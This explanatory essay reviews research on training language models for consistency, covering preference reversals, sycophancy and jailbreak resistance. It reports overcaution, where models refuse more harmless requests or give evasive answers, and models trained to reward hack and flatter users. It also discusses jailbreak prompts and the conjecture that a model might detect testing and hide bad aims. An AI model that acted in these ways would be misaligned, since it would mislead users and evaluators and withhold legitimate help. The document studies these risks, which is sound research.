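Training can also change preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices between portfolios matched the targets closely. However, training one kind of answer may not make a model's other answers consistent with it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples generated from a utility function. Their actions in economic games still sometimes conflicted with the beliefs they stated. Similarly, if a developer trained only a model's choices,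 the prices it stated might still not match them.

### Training against flattery and jailbreaks

AI researchers also use the term "consistency training" for methods that teach a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against sycophancy, which is flattery such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

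The researchers first recorded a model's response to a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" They then added a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user likes the answer 5, and trained the model to respond as it had without the cue. For jailbreaks, they trained the model to refuse a disguised request as it had refused the plain version.

On one test, this training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. A second method trained the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match. Averaged over two tests, 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeded with the second method, compared with 5.7% with the first, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 75.5% with the first.

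Ignoring irrelevant cues is different from satisfying the axioms. Suppose a model always recommends calling the safer sales lead but always puts a higher price on the riskier one, whatever the user seems to want to hear. It ignores irrelevant cues but reverses its preferences every time. Another model might adopt each user's attitude to risk and choose and set prices to match. It could satisfy the axioms in every conversation and still give two users different answers to the same question.

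Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring both kinds of consistency into one framework. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, while their method scores a group of related answers together:

training objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency score

λ sets how much consistency counts. A developer could train against preference reversals by scoring a model 0 when its choice matches the order of its prices and −1 when it doesn't. To train against flattery, the developer could score the model −1 when its answer changes with the user's opinion.

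Pres and colleagues warn that a model could score well on consistency by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers that avoid contradiction, and they recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers. They do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

### Fewer reversals without better decisions

Experiments on people show that reversals can become less common for reasons that have little to do with rationality. Collins and James had 60 people value gambles in two ways. In the traditional task, people owned a gamble and named the lowest sum they would accept for it. In the other, they started with a sum of money and named the lowest probability of winning a prize at which they would trade the money for a chance to win it.

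Reversals fell from almost half of all comparisons with the traditional task to 27% with the new one. But people contradicted themselves more often within the new task, in effect valuing a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize. Collins and James conclude that reducing reversals requires a better match with people's choices, "not necessarily rational behavior at any deeper level".

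A model could reach a reversal rate of zero by judging each lead only by its largest prize. It would always choose the lead with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job over the one with an 80% chance of a $350 job. It would also price the leads at $1,400 and $350, so its choices and prices would never disagree. If the owner let it buy leads at those prices, it would pay $1,400 for a lead worth $280 and lose $1,120 on average each time. This model violates continuity, because it treats even a tiny chance of $1,400 as being as good as $1,400 for sure.

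Correct prices can also produce a bad score. A tie counts as half a disagreement, so a model that correctly prices both leads at $280 scores 50% on this pair, and it could improve only by mispricing at least one of them.

Training to lower the rate could also push different models in opposite directions. The rate is c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v, where c is the share of choices that go to the P-bet and v is the probability that it gets the higher price. Consider two models with nearly the same rate:

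| | c | v | Rate | Rate if c falls by 0.01 | Rate if v rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.590 | 0.587 | 0.584 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.578 |

Making prices more cautious lowers model 1's reversal rate twice as fast as making choices bolder does. For model 2, making choices bolder lowers the rate four times as fast as making prices more cautious. If choices and prices were equally easy to change, training would therefore tend to make model 1 more cautious and model 2 bolder. The direction depends on whether the model's choices or its prices are already more one-sided, regardless of which serve the principal better.

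### Could training make bad behavior permanent?

Andrews's penalties would not correct a model with harmful but consistent values, because the model would not incur them. For example, the unequal values that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o could persist if all its choices were consistent with them. Some indirect evidence suggests that consistency training might even strengthen such values.

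In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models to misbehave. For example, some learned to agree with users who gave a wrong answer to a math problem, and others learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training to the models, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used.

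Training the models' internal activations to match reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased flattery by 19. Across all methods, only a quarter of the runs on flattering models reduced flattery. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to reinforce stable behavior and weaken erratic behavior. The flattering answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely.

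This helps explain why Irpan and colleagues got better results on flattery. Their models usually answered honestly when a prompt contained no misleading cue, and training extended that honesty to other prompts. Africa and Mani's models often flattered users even without the cue, so training extended the flattery. The effect also depended on earlier training, since consistency training increased flattery by about 20 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version.

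Training a model for consistency before correcting its stable faults therefore seems risky. But Africa and Mani induced the faults deliberately, and their methods rewarded similar answers rather than compliance with the axioms. A penalty for preference reversals might have the same effect, but this is still a conjecture.

### Goals and caution

There is less evidence that training for consistency would make a model pursue goals more strongly. Grace's argument gives a reason to expect this in a system that already has something like preferences. Pres and colleagues describe another way it might happen. If a model is trained to be consistent across many situations, forming a stable picture of itself may be more efficient than storing a separate response for each. The model might then recognize more easily when people are testing it, and use that knowledge to hide bad aims.

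Pres and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. They also suggest that a model trained to describe its behavior accurately might simply report that it intended to deceive. The concern seems stronger for training that penalizes inconsistency across everything a model does than for a penalty that compares only choices and prices for bets, which would put much less pressure on the model to form such a picture.

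The evidence on caution is mixed. Buchanan and Foster show that training can set a model's attitude to risk, so it could presumably also remove caution that a principal wanted. But Irpan and colleagues measured excessive caution as a side effect, since their model refused more harmless requests.

Andrews's investment penalty would not punish ordinary risk aversion, because an agent that values each additional dollar less than the last can avoid the penalty entirely. But it would discourage caution about unknown odds, which Tak and colleagues found in some models. A penalty for violating completeness would similarly conflict with Thornley's proposal to make a model safer by leaving some of its preferences incomplete. These conflicts follow from how the penalties are defined, but how much useful caution a model would lose would have to be measured.

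A developer could avoid some of these problems by deciding how cautious the model should be and training both its choices and its prices to match that level of caution. For a principal who values money by its square root, the model would learn to choose the first sales lead and to price the two leads at $224 and $56. Reversals should then become less common as a side effect. The developer could measure the reversal rate on bets left out of training, without rewarding the model for lowering it.
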